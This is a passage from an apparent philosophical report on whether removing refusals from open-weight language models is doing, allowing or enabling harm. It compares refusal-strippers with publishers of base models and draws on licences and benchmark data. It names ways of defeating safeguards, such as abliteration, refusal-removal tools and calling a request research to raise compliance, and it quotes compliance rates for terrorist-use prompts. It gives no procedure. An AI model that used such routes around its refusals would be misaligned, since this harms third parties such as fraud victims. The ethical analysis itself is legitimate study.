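Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call the third category enabling. Woollard (2019) sets out and criticises their cases in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*. In each case, a cart rolls down a hill and injures Bill. Sue does harm if she pushes the cart, allows harm if it is already rolling and she fails to put a rock in its way, and enables harm if she takes away a rock that is already in its path.

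These differ in whether something Sue did explains how she was relevant to the injury, and whether a complete causal process links what she did to the injury. Both conditions hold when she pushes the cart, and neither holds when she fails to place a rock. When she removes the rock, only the first condition holds, because no complete causal process runs from her through the cart to Bill.

Barry and Øverland classify removal differently when the cart is standing at the top of the hill with a rock holding its wheel. If Sue pulls the rock out, they count her as doing harm, because she releases energy stored in the cart. Removing a model's refusals is probably more like clearing the path of a cart that the user has already set rolling. Refusals can seem to hold a capable model's abilities in check as the rock holds the cart, but the cart rolls by itself once the rock is gone, while a downloaded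 model produces nothing until someone types a request. Barry and Øverland limited their analysis to simple physical cases, so applying it to software extends it.

Barry and Øverland think a person must accept greater losses to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and greater losses to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it. They argue that people who do or enable harm usually make someone else bear a loss, and that people who do harm have more control over whether that happens. The difference between enabling and allowing is disputable. Barry and Øverland think it is clearly wrong to save your own limb from a runaway cart by moving a rock if this clears the way for another cart to kill someone, but Woollard doesn't think this is clear at all.

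This account puts the remover and the base publisher in the same category, so a critic of removal can't use it to argue that the remover enables harm while the base publisher only allows it. On its definition, a person enables harm whenever their action is relevant to the harm but no complete causal process links the two, whether or not they removed a barrier. The base publisher's upload is also an action, and the same fraudster's choice comes between it and the harm to the pensioner. Both publishers enable harm if that choice interrupts the causal process, and both do harm if it doesn't.

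Woollard's main objection to the account uses a case in which a parked car will stop a boulder from crushing Victor, but Bob drives the car away and Victor dies. She thinks Bob does harm if the car was Victor's, but only allows harm if it was Bob's own. If every removal is enabling, it is hard to explain why who owns the car should matter so much.

The table gives each account's hardest case and what the account implies about someone who removes a model's refusals, assuming that refusals protect people as the net protects the jumper. The last column is this report's application of the criteria, none of which was designed for language models.

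| Account | Criterion | Hardest case | The remover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every removal is a doing (Quinn, Bennett) | The harm happens because of something the person did | Impoverished Village: cancelling your own donation seems only to allow deaths | Does harm |
| Every removal of a barrier to an existing threat is an allowing (Foot, Rickless) | The person lets an existing harmful sequence continue | Burning Building: the enemy seems to kill the jumper | Allows harm if the user was already set on it |
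| Some of each (McMahan) | It is an allowing only if the person provided the barrier and it either needs more from them or is not yet working | Gallows, if the trapdoor belongs to whoever pulls the lever: this may come out as an allowing | Does harm |
| Preventing people from being saved (Hanser) | The person stops a victim from getting what would have saved them | Gallows: nobody was in the course of saving the man, yet pulling the lever kills him | Does something equivalent to allowing, or worse if the refusals weren't the remover's to change |
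| Denying resources (Hall) | The person takes away a resource the victim needs | Burning Building in a place with no property rules: the enemy still seems to kill | Depends on who has a right to the refusals |
| Enabling (Barry and Øverland) | The person acts, but no complete causal process links the act to the harm | Victor's car: taking it seems much worse than Bob taking his own | Enables harm, as the base publisher probably does |

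### Whether malice distorts the cases

Rickless accepts that the enemy in Burning Building seems to kill the jumper, but he thinks it seems that way because the enemy is malicious. McMahan had described a variant in which the firefighter himself moves the net to catch other people who are about to fall, and there the firefighter seems only to allow the first jumper's death. Rickless thinks a passer-by who moved the net for the same reason would also only allow the death, and he concludes that removing a net without malice is no worse than allowing harm.

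However, the variant both removes a bad motive and supplies an excellent one. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* mentions a man who has neither. He pulls his own net from under a jumper because he doesn't want the heat to damage its expensive frame. Many people would still call what he does murder, even though he bears the jumper no ill will.

The survey also compares two cases with the same motive. In both, a man needs a net to save his wife, who is trapped in another burning building. The survey argues that he may take the net from under the jumper if it is his own, but not if it belongs to the jumper. If that is right, malice can't be the whole explanation, and ownership is probably part of it.

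Rickless's warning is still useful, because it is easy to picture a remover as someone who wants the fraud to happen. Suppose the remover only wants a model that will help novelists write violent scenes. This person isn't much like either the enemy or someone saving five lives. The man worried about the frame is a closer match, except that he can see the person who is about to die.

A better comparison might be someone who takes down a net from under a bridge, where painters occasionally fall, because he wants the netting for his garden. He has no malice and no particular victim in mind, but he still seems to endanger the painters, and it would be odd to say that he only declined to help them. If the refusals were protecting people as the net was, a harmless motive isn't enough to make removing them a case of merely allowing harm.

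### McMahan's three questions

McMahan's account most clearly separates a stranger from the developer. He extended it in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), partly through a well-known case in which a woman wakes up to find her body connected to a sick violinist, who will die of kidney disease if she disconnects herself.

McMahan thinks that the woman would be letting the violinist die if she disconnected herself from him. But if his enemy disconnected him, the enemy would be killing him, although the physical act is the same. Whether the act is forceful doesn't matter either. McMahan describes a swimmer who tries to save a drowning man, finds that the man's panic is about to drown them both, and has to shove him away. The swimmer also lets the man die. The woman and the swimmer only stop saving someone, because they withdraw protection they had been supplying, while the enemy removes protection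 that the woman was supplying.

Under McMahan's rule, removing a barrier merely allows harm if the person who removes it also provided it, and the barrier either isn't self-sustaining or isn't yet operative. Otherwise, removing it counts as doing harm. For a model's refusals, the answer therefore depends on whether the person removing them also provided them, whether they are self-sustaining, and whether they are already operative.

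The first question is who provided the refusals. The developer did, not the remover, and that settles the remover's case whatever the other answers are. McMahan makes an exception for people who act on the provider's behalf. A doctor who disconnects the woman from the violinist at her request lets him die, just as she would have if she had disconnected herself. A contractor whom a developer hires to strip its model would be in the doctor's position. A stranger whose licence allows changes to the model would not be, because having the developer's permission is different from acting on its behalf.

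People can also provide protection without knowing it. In another of McMahan's examples, the prow of a boat gently pushes an unconscious man towards the shore, and the skipper is unknowingly saving him. Similarly, developers whose models picked up refusals from ChatGPT's answers provided those refusals, even if they never decided to.

The next question is whether the barrier sustains itself. Trained refusals do, since they keep working in every downloaded copy even if the developer goes out of business. On McMahan's account, a filter that a company runs on its own servers does not, because it depends on the company's machines. He counts protection as continuing, rather than self-sustaining, if it depends on resources that properly belong to the provider, even when the provider doesn't have to do anything more.

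The last is whether the barrier is already operative. The net is already under the falling man, but the donation in Impoverished Village hasn't left the donor's account. Refusals in an unreleased model are like the donation. If nobody outside the company can use the model, the refusals aren't yet protecting the public from anyone.

On these answers, a developer that trains refusals into a model and removes them before release merely allows any harm they would have prevented, but a stranger who removes them after release does harm. This holds even if both make exactly the same edit to the same weights.

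This helps the developer less than it seems to. Removing the refusals may count as allowing harm, but publishing the model is a separate act, and it puts the developer in the same position as the publisher of a base model.

McMahan adds a qualification for people who created the danger they were holding back. If someone endangers another person, shields her for a while and then stops, stopping is in itself letting die, but it makes the original act of endangering her a killing. Developers build a model's abilities as well as its refusals, so they may often be in this position, most obviously when they switch off a filter on a model they host.

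It isn't clear how serious it is to stop shielding people from a danger you created. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case, discussed by Hanna, in which a woman put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it this afternoon. It seems she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, so failing to warn him is worse than an ordinary failure to help. But suppose five people are about to drink the tea and she can reach them only by driving over an innocent person. It seems she may not do this, although if she had to kill either one person or five, she should normally kill the one. So failing to warn the five doesn't seem as bad as killing them.

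Suppose a developer publishes a model that refuses and removes the refusals a year later. McMahan's closest case is about a factory pipe that cracked in an earthquake. A worker sealed it before any poison reached the water supply. Years later he removes the seal, and someone dies. He provided the seal, but it no longer needed anything from him, and people would have been safe if he had stayed away. McMahan compares him to a rescuer who brings a drowning man to shore and then carries him back out to sea. Like the seal, published refusals are self-sustaining and operative. On this account, a developer that removes them does harm just as a stranger would, and the fact that it added them does not excuse it.

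Persson and Savulescu, by contrast, think it absurd that withdrawing aid could be wrong if never supplying it would have been permissible. If this were true in general, a developer that was free to release a model without refusals would also be free to remove them later. The principle may be right about medical treatment, which is what they were discussing, but the pipe seems to be a counterexample. Suppose a passer-by sealed it, taking a risk nobody could have demanded of him. He had no duty to seal the pipe, but it would be wrong for him to unseal it once a town is drinking the water.

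Their main objection to McMahan is harder to answer. Saying that a resource "properly" belongs to someone already implies something about what that person may do with it. They suspect that McMahan classifies some withdrawals as letting die because he already thinks them permissible. The same circularity would undermine the simple argument, which concludes that removal is worse because the remover does harm. If we must first decide that the remover had no right to take out the refusals, calling the removal "doing harm" gives us no further reason to think it worse.

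The objection matters more for the hosted filter than for the stranger, because the stranger's case depends on a plain fact about who put the refusals there. But it is fair to ask why this fact should matter so much. McMahan accepts that someone who breeds fish and then takes them out of his own aquarium lets them die, whereas someone who takes fish out of the sea kills them. Persson and Savulescu imagine that one fish from the sea has slipped into the aquarium. On this view, when the owner empties it, he apparently kills that fish but lets the others die. McMahan suggested in 1993 that once we see where the intuitions behind the distinction between killing and letting die come from, they may not seem as well grounded as one could wish.

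Hartford's case raises a similar doubt. He didn't provide the refusals in the WizardLM data, so under a literal reading of the rule his deletions count as doing harm, although a developer who wrote the same examples from scratch would have deleted nothing. It may be more sensible to say that Hartford didn't remove a barrier from anything the public was using, because his own model never had the refusals and the original WizardLM kept them.

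### The original still refuses

Someone who abliterates a finished model removes the refusals from a downloaded copy, while the original keeps refusing as before. This adds an unguarded copy to the world but doesn't take away anyone's existing protection, as pulling away a jumper's safety net would.

Suppose, adapting the circular saw example from the discussion of omissions, that someone buys a saw with a blade guard, builds exact replicas without the guard and gives them away. The original saw is as safe as before. If someone using a replica loses a finger, the replica maker seems to be in much the same position as a factory that never fitted guards. On this view, someone who removes a model's refusals and releases the result becomes another publisher of a base model, since both have released a compliant model alongside the models that refuse.

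The remover's critics can fairly reply that a barrier can stop protecting people even though nobody has touched it. If someone copies the key to a block of flats and hands out the copies, the lock is undamaged, but the residents have lost most of the protection it gave them. Similarly, refusals protect people only from users who can't get around them, and once a copy without refusals is online, a fraudster can use that instead of the original.

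So the remover can't simply say that the original is still there. But the same reply applies to the base publisher, because an equally capable model that never had refusals gives the fraudster just as good a way around the original's refusals. Similarly, the residents would be no safer if someone had opened a second, unlocked entrance instead of copying the key.

Before either release, the pensioner was protected because the fraudster couldn't get a compliant model this capable. Either release would end that protection. If the lack of such a model counts as a barrier, neither publisher provided it, so on McMahan's rule both do harm by removing it. Otherwise, neither publisher has removed a barrier, and both have only supplied the fraudster with a tool.

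The remover did delete the refusals in the copy on their own computer. But until the upload, those refusals could only block requests from people using that computer. They weren't protecting the pensioner from the fraudster, who had no access to that copy.

Some removals do resemble taking the net. An intruder might strip the refusals from a model that a company runs on its own servers, so that every user gets a compliant model without being told. Someone with access to a download page might replace the original file with an altered one of the same name, and a school might then install it for its pupils, believing that it refuses. The school would lose protection it was counting on, but nobody loses such protection when an altered copy is openly labelled and posted on a separate page.

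This kind of reliance may make some removals worse than failures to help. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly by using cases where people act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle will stay in place. The school acts on such a belief, and so do the painters on the bridge if they work without harnesses because they know about the net.

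It is harder to find anyone who relies in this way on the absence of altered copies. The original developer might, if it published the weights only because it expected the refusals to last. That expectation would be hard to defend in 2026, when Hugging Face hosts thousands of altered models. The pensioner may never have heard of the model, and she hasn't taken any risk because of its refusals.

The copying objection therefore weakens the verdict against the stranger under McMahan's rule. The rule assumes that someone was safe because of the barrier and would have stayed safe if the remover had left it alone. Both may be true of the pensioner. But the pensioner was also safe because no compliant model was available, and would have stayed safe if the base publisher had not released one.

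### Private removal and publication

If the harm comes through the copy that the remover adds, it matters a great deal who can use that copy. Suppose that a novelist strips the refusals from a model on her laptop, uses it to write a murder scene and never shares the model. The fraudster is no better equipped than before, so any harm that follows would have to come from the novelist herself. If she used the model to defraud someone, she would be doing harm in the ordinary sense, and we could explain what she had done wrong without a theory of barriers.

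She may still run a risk, since a thief might steal the laptop and post the model online. She would then only have failed to prevent the release, like the developer whose unreleased model was stolen. If she uploads the model herself, the release is her own act. The distinction between doing and allowing therefore does separate keeping an altered model from publishing it, and it applies just as well to a model that never had refusals.

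Some arrangements fall in between. The novelist could give a copy to one colleague she knows well, which is risky mainly if she has misjudged the colleague or the colleague passes it on. A business could run an altered model on its own servers and sell access to many strangers. It can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, so it has more control over how the model is used than someone who uploads the weights, and less of an excuse if it learns about a fraud and lets it continue.

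Someone could also publish a tool that removes refusals without publishing any altered model. Like the remover, the toolmaker leaves every published model's refusals in place. On Barry and Øverland's definition, the toolmaker presumably enables some of the harm that follows, although another person must first choose to run the tool. The tool could have a much larger effect than any single altered model. 10a Labs found a steep rise in new uncensored originals after one largely automatic tool appeared, though the timing alone doesn't show how much of the increase the tool caused.

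## Who owns the safeguard

Several philosophers think the morality of removing a barrier depends partly on whose barrier it is. A refusal is an unusual thing to own, because it is a tendency in a file that one company made and thousands of strangers have copied, and most of the people it protects have never heard of it. People who defend models without refusals also appeal to ownership, arguing that someone who downloads a model may do as they like with it on their own computer.

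### Victor's car

In one version of the case, Bob has a snake bite and needs to reach a hospital, but the car he would take is shielding Victor from the boulder. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, explains why she thinks Bob does harm by driving off if the car is Victor's, but not if it is Bob's own. She later added that Bob may save his life by taking his own car but not by taking Victor's.

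Bob makes the same movements in both versions. Ownership matters because Woollard normally treats the absence of a barrier as a background condition, but makes an exception when the barrier belongs to the victim. Bob's driving contributes to Victor's death only by clearing the boulder's path. His driving would have been irrelevant if the boulder had been too big for a car to stop. If a clear path is a background condition, then so is whatever Bob did to clear it, and he merely allows the harm.

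If the car is Victor's, though, its absence deprives him of protection he had provided for himself. Woollard thinks this makes the absence part of the sequence leading to Victor's death, but not part of every sequence it affects. For example, if plants later grow where the car used to block the sun, its absence is only a background condition for their growth.

Persson and Savulescu suspected McMahan of deciding who "properly" owned a resource by first deciding what people might do with it. Woollard accepts that her distinction depends on who has a claim to what. She thinks it should, because doing harm is a way of intruding on other people, and whether Bob intrudes on Victor depends on what belongs to Victor. This reply is reasonable when we can tell who owns the barrier without first deciding whether removing it was wrong, which is usually easy with cars but much harder with refusals.

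### Hartford's four arguments

Hartford accepts that refusals are good in a chatbot that a company offers to the public as a web service, and that spreading bomb-making instructions is not a worthy goal. He gives four reasons why models without refusals should also exist.

One of his arguments is that people have different values. He says open models trained on ChatGPT's answers pick up American popular culture and a progressive political bias, and he thinks Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans each deserve a model of their own. This is a better argument for models with different refusals than for models with none, since a religious group might want a model that refuses more than ChatGPT does.

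He also argues that refusals block legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with murderers in it, erotic roleplay, or learning how a bomb works out of curiosity. This is a good reason to remove mistaken refusals, but a weaker reason to publish a model that will also write emails for fraudsters, unless novelists can't get what they need any other way.

His argument from composability is that people who want to build their own values into a model need one that follows instructions and has no values built in. A base publisher can supply such a model directly. If it is as good as the remover's, as it is in a matched pair, these builders don't need anyone to strip the refusals from another company's model.

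These three arguments are about the benefits of having models without refusals, and either publisher could provide those benefits. Hartford's remaining argument claims a right. He writes, "It's my computer, it should do what I want," and compares the model to his toaster, car, lighter and knife. If he is right, this would answer the complaint that the remover had no business altering the model. As a defence of publishing, the argument needs more steps than he gives:

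1. My computer belongs to me, and so does the copy of the model on it.
2. I may decide what my belongings do, as long as I don't wrong anyone.
3. A model that refuses my request isn't doing what I decided.
4. So I may change my copy so that it stops refusing.
5. If I may change my copy, I may publish the changed version.
6. The people who download it are responsible for what they do with it.
7. So I may publish a model whose refusals I have removed.

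Step 1 is true of the computer, but the copy of the model comes with a licence. The copy probably still belongs to Hartford in Woollard's weak sense, since she counts a car as Bob's even if he has only rented or borrowed it. But belonging in this sense doesn't include the right to alter or destroy a thing. Someone who rents a car can choose where to drive it but has no right to take out the brakes. To reach step 4, Hartford needs either full ownership of the copy or the developer's permission.

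Step 2 has exceptions. Woollard thinks a garden can still be mine if I have to let the council dig it up to maintain the pipes, and my car is still mine if I have to drive a stranger who is having a heart attack to hospital. The exceptions need good reasons, and there can't be so many that I lose my authority over the thing. A ban on altering a model at home would be a serious restriction because it would limit what adults can read and write in private, but a ban on uploading the result would leave most of that freedom intact.

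Step 5 is the weakest, and Hartford never defends it. If I own a car, I may take out its brakes and leave it in my garage, but I may not give it to anyone who asks and intends to drive it through town. So the argument defends a novelist who keeps an altered model on her laptop much better than it defends the remover. Step 6 doesn't solve this problem, because even though the driver would be responsible for driving without brakes, I would still have supplied the car.

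The argument has the same gap when a base publisher uses it. The publisher is in a slightly better position at step 1, because it usually made the model and doesn't need anyone's permission to change it.

### Three possible owners

Suppose the person who downloaded the copy owns it and has every right to alter it. Removing its refusals then looks like Bob driving away in his own car, so the remover would merely allow harm. But Woollard adds a qualification to deal with guns. Pulling a gun's trigger often removes a barrier called the sear, which belongs to the gunman, so the test as first stated would imply that he merely allows his victim's death. Woollard replies that the sear is part of what makes the gun dangerous. She argues that a rule against disabling protection from a threat that my own belongings pose does not force me to put them at other people's service. Someone who takes the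 muzzle off his own dog in a crowded park, for example, is doing more than declining to lend the crowd a muzzle.

Refusals hold back the same model that would otherwise write the fraudster's email, much as the sear holds back a gun's hammer. The comparison isn't exact, because the sear also helps to create the pressure that fires the gun, while refusals add nothing to what a model can do. But a downloader gets the refusals and the abilities together, in the same weights, so it seems fair to treat the whole model as the property that poses the threat. If so, the remover's ownership of the copy doesn't make removing the refusals a case of merely allowing harm. Ownership doesn't help the base model's publisher either, because it has also released something of its own that poses a threat.

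This doesn't show that either publisher does harm to the pensioner, since in both cases the fraudster's own choice may still interrupt the sequence.

The refusals might instead belong to the developer that trained them into the model. On Woollard's account, that doesn't settle whether the remover does harm, because the developer is neither the victim nor the person removing the barrier. In an endnote, she treats a third party's resource as the victim's if its provider intends the victim to use it. If the provider doesn't intend this and the victim isn't using the resource, she counts it as the agent's. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (Blair, 2015), a review of her later book, describes a similar condition, that the third party must have legitimately authorised the barrier to protect the victim. We therefore need to know who the developer meant the refusals to protect.

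The developer may be one of the safeguard's owners. Hartford points out that alignment, his word for the training that makes a model refuse, also protects a company politically, legally and in public relations. A company might train a model not to write insults mainly to avoid embarrassing headlines. Removing that refusal may wrong the company, but it doesn't take away something the company provided for the sake of the people who get insulted. Many refusals probably protect both the company and other people. Others serve no purpose that the developer chose, because the model picked them up from ChatGPT's answers.

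The last possible owners are the people whom refusals protect. The pensioner doesn't own the refusals just because she needs protection, any more than a drowning man owns the nearest rope because he needs it. Her best argument is that the developer trained the model to refuse to write fraudulent emails so that people like her would keep their savings. She would then be the intended beneficiary of the refusals, as the jumper in Burning Building is of the firefighter's net. It probably doesn't matter that the developer had nobody in particular in mind, since a net under a bridge is meant for any painter who falls.

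It is less clear what the pensioner's claim would cover. The original model still refuses, so someone who removes the refusals from a copy wrongs her by taking something of hers only if she has a claim to the refusals in every copy, including those on strangers' computers. Woollard says that owning something gives a person no authority over "the resources of others". It would also be strange if she could insist that copies of this model refuse but had no say over an equally capable model from another company, when the fraudster could use either to rob her. Her savings do belong to her, so she has a complaint against anyone who wrongfully helps to take them, whichever model the fraudster used.

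### What licences allow

Some licences let people remove refusals and others forbid it. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* page, which offers a model from the developer Z.ai, lists the MIT License alongside one of NVIDIA's own agreements. The MIT License lets anyone alter and redistribute a work if they keep the copyright and permission notice, and it sets no conditions on what the altered version does. Under the other agreement, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April, users are "free to create and distribute Derivative Works," subject to the rest of its terms.

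Meta describes its Llama licence as permissive, but with restrictions meant to help ensure responsible use. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bars users from acting to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", or from facilitating this. A licensee who publishes a tool for removing refusals from Llama models might therefore break the policy without altering a model.

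A separate NVIDIA licence, the Open Model License Agreement, ends users' rights if they disable a safety guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". An earlier version had no exception for substitute guardrails. The exception presumably lets a business replace a model's refusals with a filter on its own servers. It wouldn't help someone who uploads the altered weights, because the people who download them can run the model without the filter.

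Neither quoted clause mentions refusals, but "safety measures" and "safety guardrail" both seem broad enough to include them. If so, someone who removes a Llama model's refusals and publishes the result breaks a condition on which Meta supplied the model. That is a reason to think removal is worse in this case, since a base publisher that built its own model has broken no such condition. But the wrong is to Meta, and it is minor compared with helping someone to rob a pensioner. Removal also doesn't always involve this wrong, since a remover who started from a model under the MIT License wouldn't commit it. And a base publisher could break an agreement of its own, for instance if it had promised a regulator to add refusals.

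### Whose complaint a developer can waive

A developer that publishes a model under the MIT License can hardly complain when someone alters it. But people can normally waive only their own complaints. If a landlord lets a tenant remove the fire door from the tenant's flat, the landlord can't complain about the missing door, but the neighbours can if smoke from a fire in the flat fills the corridor. They may also have a complaint against the landlord for allowing the removal.

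In the same way, the developer's permission doesn't waive any complaint the pensioner has. It may make the developer partly responsible for what happens to her, particularly if the developer knew that people would remove the model's refusals and publish the result. A licence that makes the user responsible for obeying the law may settle matters between the developer and the user, but it can't waive the complaints of third parties like the pensioner, who didn't agree to it.

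A better reply for the remover is that the licence would be evidence that the pensioner never had a claim to the refusals, even though it wouldn't waive a claim she did have. On Woollard's account, her claim depends on the developer having provided the refusals for her. A developer that lets everyone remove them may not have done this, just as someone who puts out a bench with a "please take" sign hasn't promised passers-by a seat.

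On this reply, someone who removed refusals from a Llama model might do harm to the pensioner, because Meta's ban suggests that the company meant the protection to last. Someone who removed the same refusals from a model under the MIT License would merely allow the harm. But the risk to the pensioner is the same in both cases, and it is hard to believe that the wrong to her depends on the wording of a licence she has never read. The licence mainly affects what the remover owes the developer, whereas the ownership of Victor's car affects what Bob takes from Victor.

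A provider may also have duties to people who rely on its protection, even if it still owns that protection. Woollard describes a donor whose savings account interest has gone to a village every month for over a year. She thinks he merely allows harm if he withdraws the money, but that he may have to give the villagers notice once they rely on it. It seems reasonable to expect similar notice from a developer that drops refusals from the next version of a model used in schools.

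### Refusals that protect the user

Some refusals mainly protect the person making the request, for example when someone asks about harming themselves or taking a dangerous amount of a drug. Hartford's ownership argument works best here, because the person who wants the refusals removed is the person they protect. If Victor knew the boulder was coming and asked Bob to drive his car away, Bob would not be intruding on him as he does when he takes the car without asking. Similarly, an adult who understands the risk and removes these refusals from her own copy doesn't wrong herself or anyone else, except perhaps the developer if its licence forbids it.

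Someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads it can't accept the risk on behalf of the people who download it, so those people need to know what they are getting before they accept it themselves. A clear label is enough for most adults, but not for a teenager who finds the model on a shared laptop. It may also not be enough for someone in a crisis, who may have chosen the model because of the crisis rather than after weighing the risk.

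Blair discusses a case of Woollard's in which a woman fed up with car thieves removes the brake cable from her own car. A thief steals the car, can't stop on a hill, and dies. She owned the car and he had no right to it, but she still seems to have done him harm. Woollard's explanation, as Blair presents it, is that people normally assume cars have brake cables, so the absence of one can be part of the harmful sequence. Blair objects that if owners in the area regularly removed their brake cables and the thieves knew it, this account would imply that she merely allowed the death. He thinks she would still be doing harm.

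Even if Blair is right about that, a thief who knows the brakes may be missing has less to complain about than one who doesn't. Someone who downloads a model labelled "uncensored" is more like the thief who knows, but someone who downloads an instruct model with a sparse description may expect it to refuse as other chatbots do. When refusals protect the user, a publisher whose model never had them, and who doesn't say so, can treat users worse than someone who removes refusals and advertises it. Röttger made a similar complaint about Mistral.

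A label doesn't protect the pensioner, who never downloads the model, and the fraudster can't waive her protection by accepting the risks of using it. A remover could partly meet this objection by removing only the refusals that protect the user and those that protect nobody, such as the refusal to solve the spy puzzle. This would be difficult because people may ask how much of a medicine is dangerous in the same words whether they are thinking of taking it or of giving it to somebody else. Abliteration doesn't distinguish between these refusals if it suppresses whatever pattern the model's refusals have in common. So a remover who defends the upload by saying that adults may take their own risks has usually also made it easier for them to put other people at risk. The same is true of a base publisher whose model has no refusals to protect either users or other people.

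## How much harm each publisher adds

A fraudster who uses a newly published model to rob a pensioner might have used another model without it. The harm a release adds is therefore less than the total harm people do with the model, and it can be close to nothing.

### Four numbers

We can estimate the added harm by multiplying four numbers:

- the people who get a compliant model this capable only because of this release
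- the share of them who try to hurt someone with it
- the added chance that an attempt succeeds, compared with the best tool they would otherwise have had
- the average harm when an attempt succeeds

Suppose 50,000 people download a base publisher's model, and 20 per cent of them have no equal alternative. A remover's model is downloaded by 200,000 people, but only 5 per cent of them have no equal alternative, because similar models are already online. Each release then gives 10,000 people access to a model they could not have matched elsewhere. If the remover were instead the first to strip the refusals from a capable new model, and 60 per cent of the 200,000 had no equal alternative, that number would rise to 120,000 for the remover's release.

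To estimate harm from the number of people, suppose that one person in 500 attempts a fraud, that the model raises the chance of success from 30 to 40 per cent, and that each successful fraud costs the victim £4,000.

| Invented release | Downloads | No equal alternative | People added | Fraudsters among them | Extra successful frauds | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base publisher | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 | 20 | 2 | £8,000 |
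| Remover, similar models already online | 200,000 | 5% | 10,000 | 20 | 2 | £8,000 |
| Remover, first to strip a new model | 200,000 | 60% | 120,000 | 240 | 24 | £96,000 |

The remover in the last row does twelve times as much harm as the one in the row above, with the same number of downloads, because the two cases differ only in what was already online.

Most real releases are much smaller than these. Lin and colleagues found an average of 15,461 downloads for each model they identified, but a few very popular models raise that average, and fewer than 8 per cent had more than 10,000. Download counts also don't show how many different people downloaded a model or what else they could have used. Nobody has measured the values in the third column of the table, which matter most.

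The figures in that column also depend on how soon someone else would have removed the model's refusals. If a second remover would have published an equally good copy a week later, the first adds only a week of access. The 120,000 in the last row is right only if nobody else would have published such a copy for a long time.

The people a removal adds are those who could neither strip the model themselves nor word a request so that the original complied. They are less skilled on average than typical downloaders. They may be able to send fraudulent emails, but they are less likely to succeed at something difficult, such as breaking into a company's network. An estimate of the harm should therefore use the share of this group who misuse the model and their chance of success, which could be quite different from the figures for everyone who downloads it.

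### When the totals match

The first two releases in the table add the same harm, so a critic who thinks the remover's release is worse needs a reason other than added harm. The remover may have broken the original developer's licence, which is a minor wrong to the developer. The two publishers may also have known or wanted different things, but two publishers of base models could differ in the same way.

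The two publishers do differ in how often fraudsters use their models. If one downloader in 500 is a fraudster in both cases, 100 fraudsters use the base publisher's model and 400 use the remover's. Only 20 in each group lacked an equal alternative. The remover's model is therefore involved in many more frauds, although most of them would have happened without it. If publishers bear some responsibility whenever a fraudster uses their model, the remover bears about four times as much as the base publisher, but only because its model was downloaded more. If the download figures were swapped, the base publisher would bear more, so this difference is no reason to think removal itself is worse.

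Another difference probably favours the remover. Many people have usually tried a model before anyone removes its refusals, so the remover has a fair idea of what it can do. A company that releases a new model knows less. Two releases can have the same expected harm but very different worst cases, and it seems reasonable to hold a publisher to a higher standard when it can't tell how bad the worst case is.

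### How much refusals hold people back

The added chance of success depends partly on how often the original model would have refused. Tech Against Terrorism's statement *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), which launched its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, describes a pilot test of 27 leading models. The testers used almost 2,500 prompts drawn from real terrorist uses and asked each question once, with no follow-up. Two of the models were open models whose refusals somebody had removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

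The difference removal makes is smaller than those percentages, because the ordinary models did not refuse very reliably. Across the whole test, 57 per cent of responses were full refusals, and another 15 per cent opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of responses gave an attacker help beyond what a web search easily finds. Describing the same request as research raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent, so someone willing to lie about their purpose gains less from a stripped model than someone who isn't.

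Removing refusals also takes away more protection on some subjects than on others. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms.

The two stripped models and two Mistral models ranked lowest. Tech Against Terrorism does not name the Mistral versions or say whether Mistral had trained them to refuse, so they can't represent the base publisher in the matched pair. Their ranking still suggests that a model can rank near the bottom without anyone having tampered with it.

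The organisation calls its results a conservative floor because the pilot used only English, covered 26 of 151 kinds of misuse, and did not account for real users who keep trying after a refusal. That is a fair description of how much help the models give, but the pilot probably overstates how much a determined person gains from removal. Persistent users would get more help from the ordinary models but little more from the stripped ones, which already comply with nearly everything. The pilot also included only two stripped models, and others may comply less.

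Some commercial chatbots have been no better at refusing than the stripped models. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, Meta AI assisted in 97 per cent of responses in another set of tests and Perplexity in all of them, though Meta said it had since taken steps to fix the problem. On questions like these, someone with access to an ordinary chatbot would have gained little from a stripped model except privacy, which any open-weight model offers, including one that never had refusals.

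### Knowledge and willingness

Refusals might also not matter if the model doesn't know enough to give useful help. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured willingness and knowledge separately. It tested models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters.

Researchers measured each model's willingness to help by asking it over a thousand dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and having another AI system judge whether it complied. They measured its knowledge with a multiple-choice test of related but harmless facts, which models rarely refuse to answer. They then multiplied the two scores. They call the difference between a model's result before and after someone removes its refusals the "safety gap".

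Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous questions, while the altered ones complied with up to 95 per cent. Removing refusals made no significant difference to the models' knowledge. With or without refusals, the Llama models' accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55 per cent for the smallest to about 85 per cent for the largest. If altered versions of these two complied 95 per cent of the time, their combined scores (compliance multiplied by accuracy) would be about 0.52 and 0.81, while most of the originals scored below 0.05. The gap grows with the size of the model, so the first publisher to remove refusals from a very capable model probably adds more harm than the first to remove them from a weak one.

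The combined score only roughly measures what we want to know. Random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right on a four-option test, so 55 per cent represents less knowledge than it seems to. The researchers also warn that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones, which would make their measure too high.

A bigger problem with using the safety gap to measure added harm is that it compares a stripped model with its own original. A fraudster who can't get that stripped model will use the best alternative he can find, which may well be another stripped model. The fortieth copy of a stripped model has the same safety gap as the first, but it adds almost no harm because he could already use one of the others.

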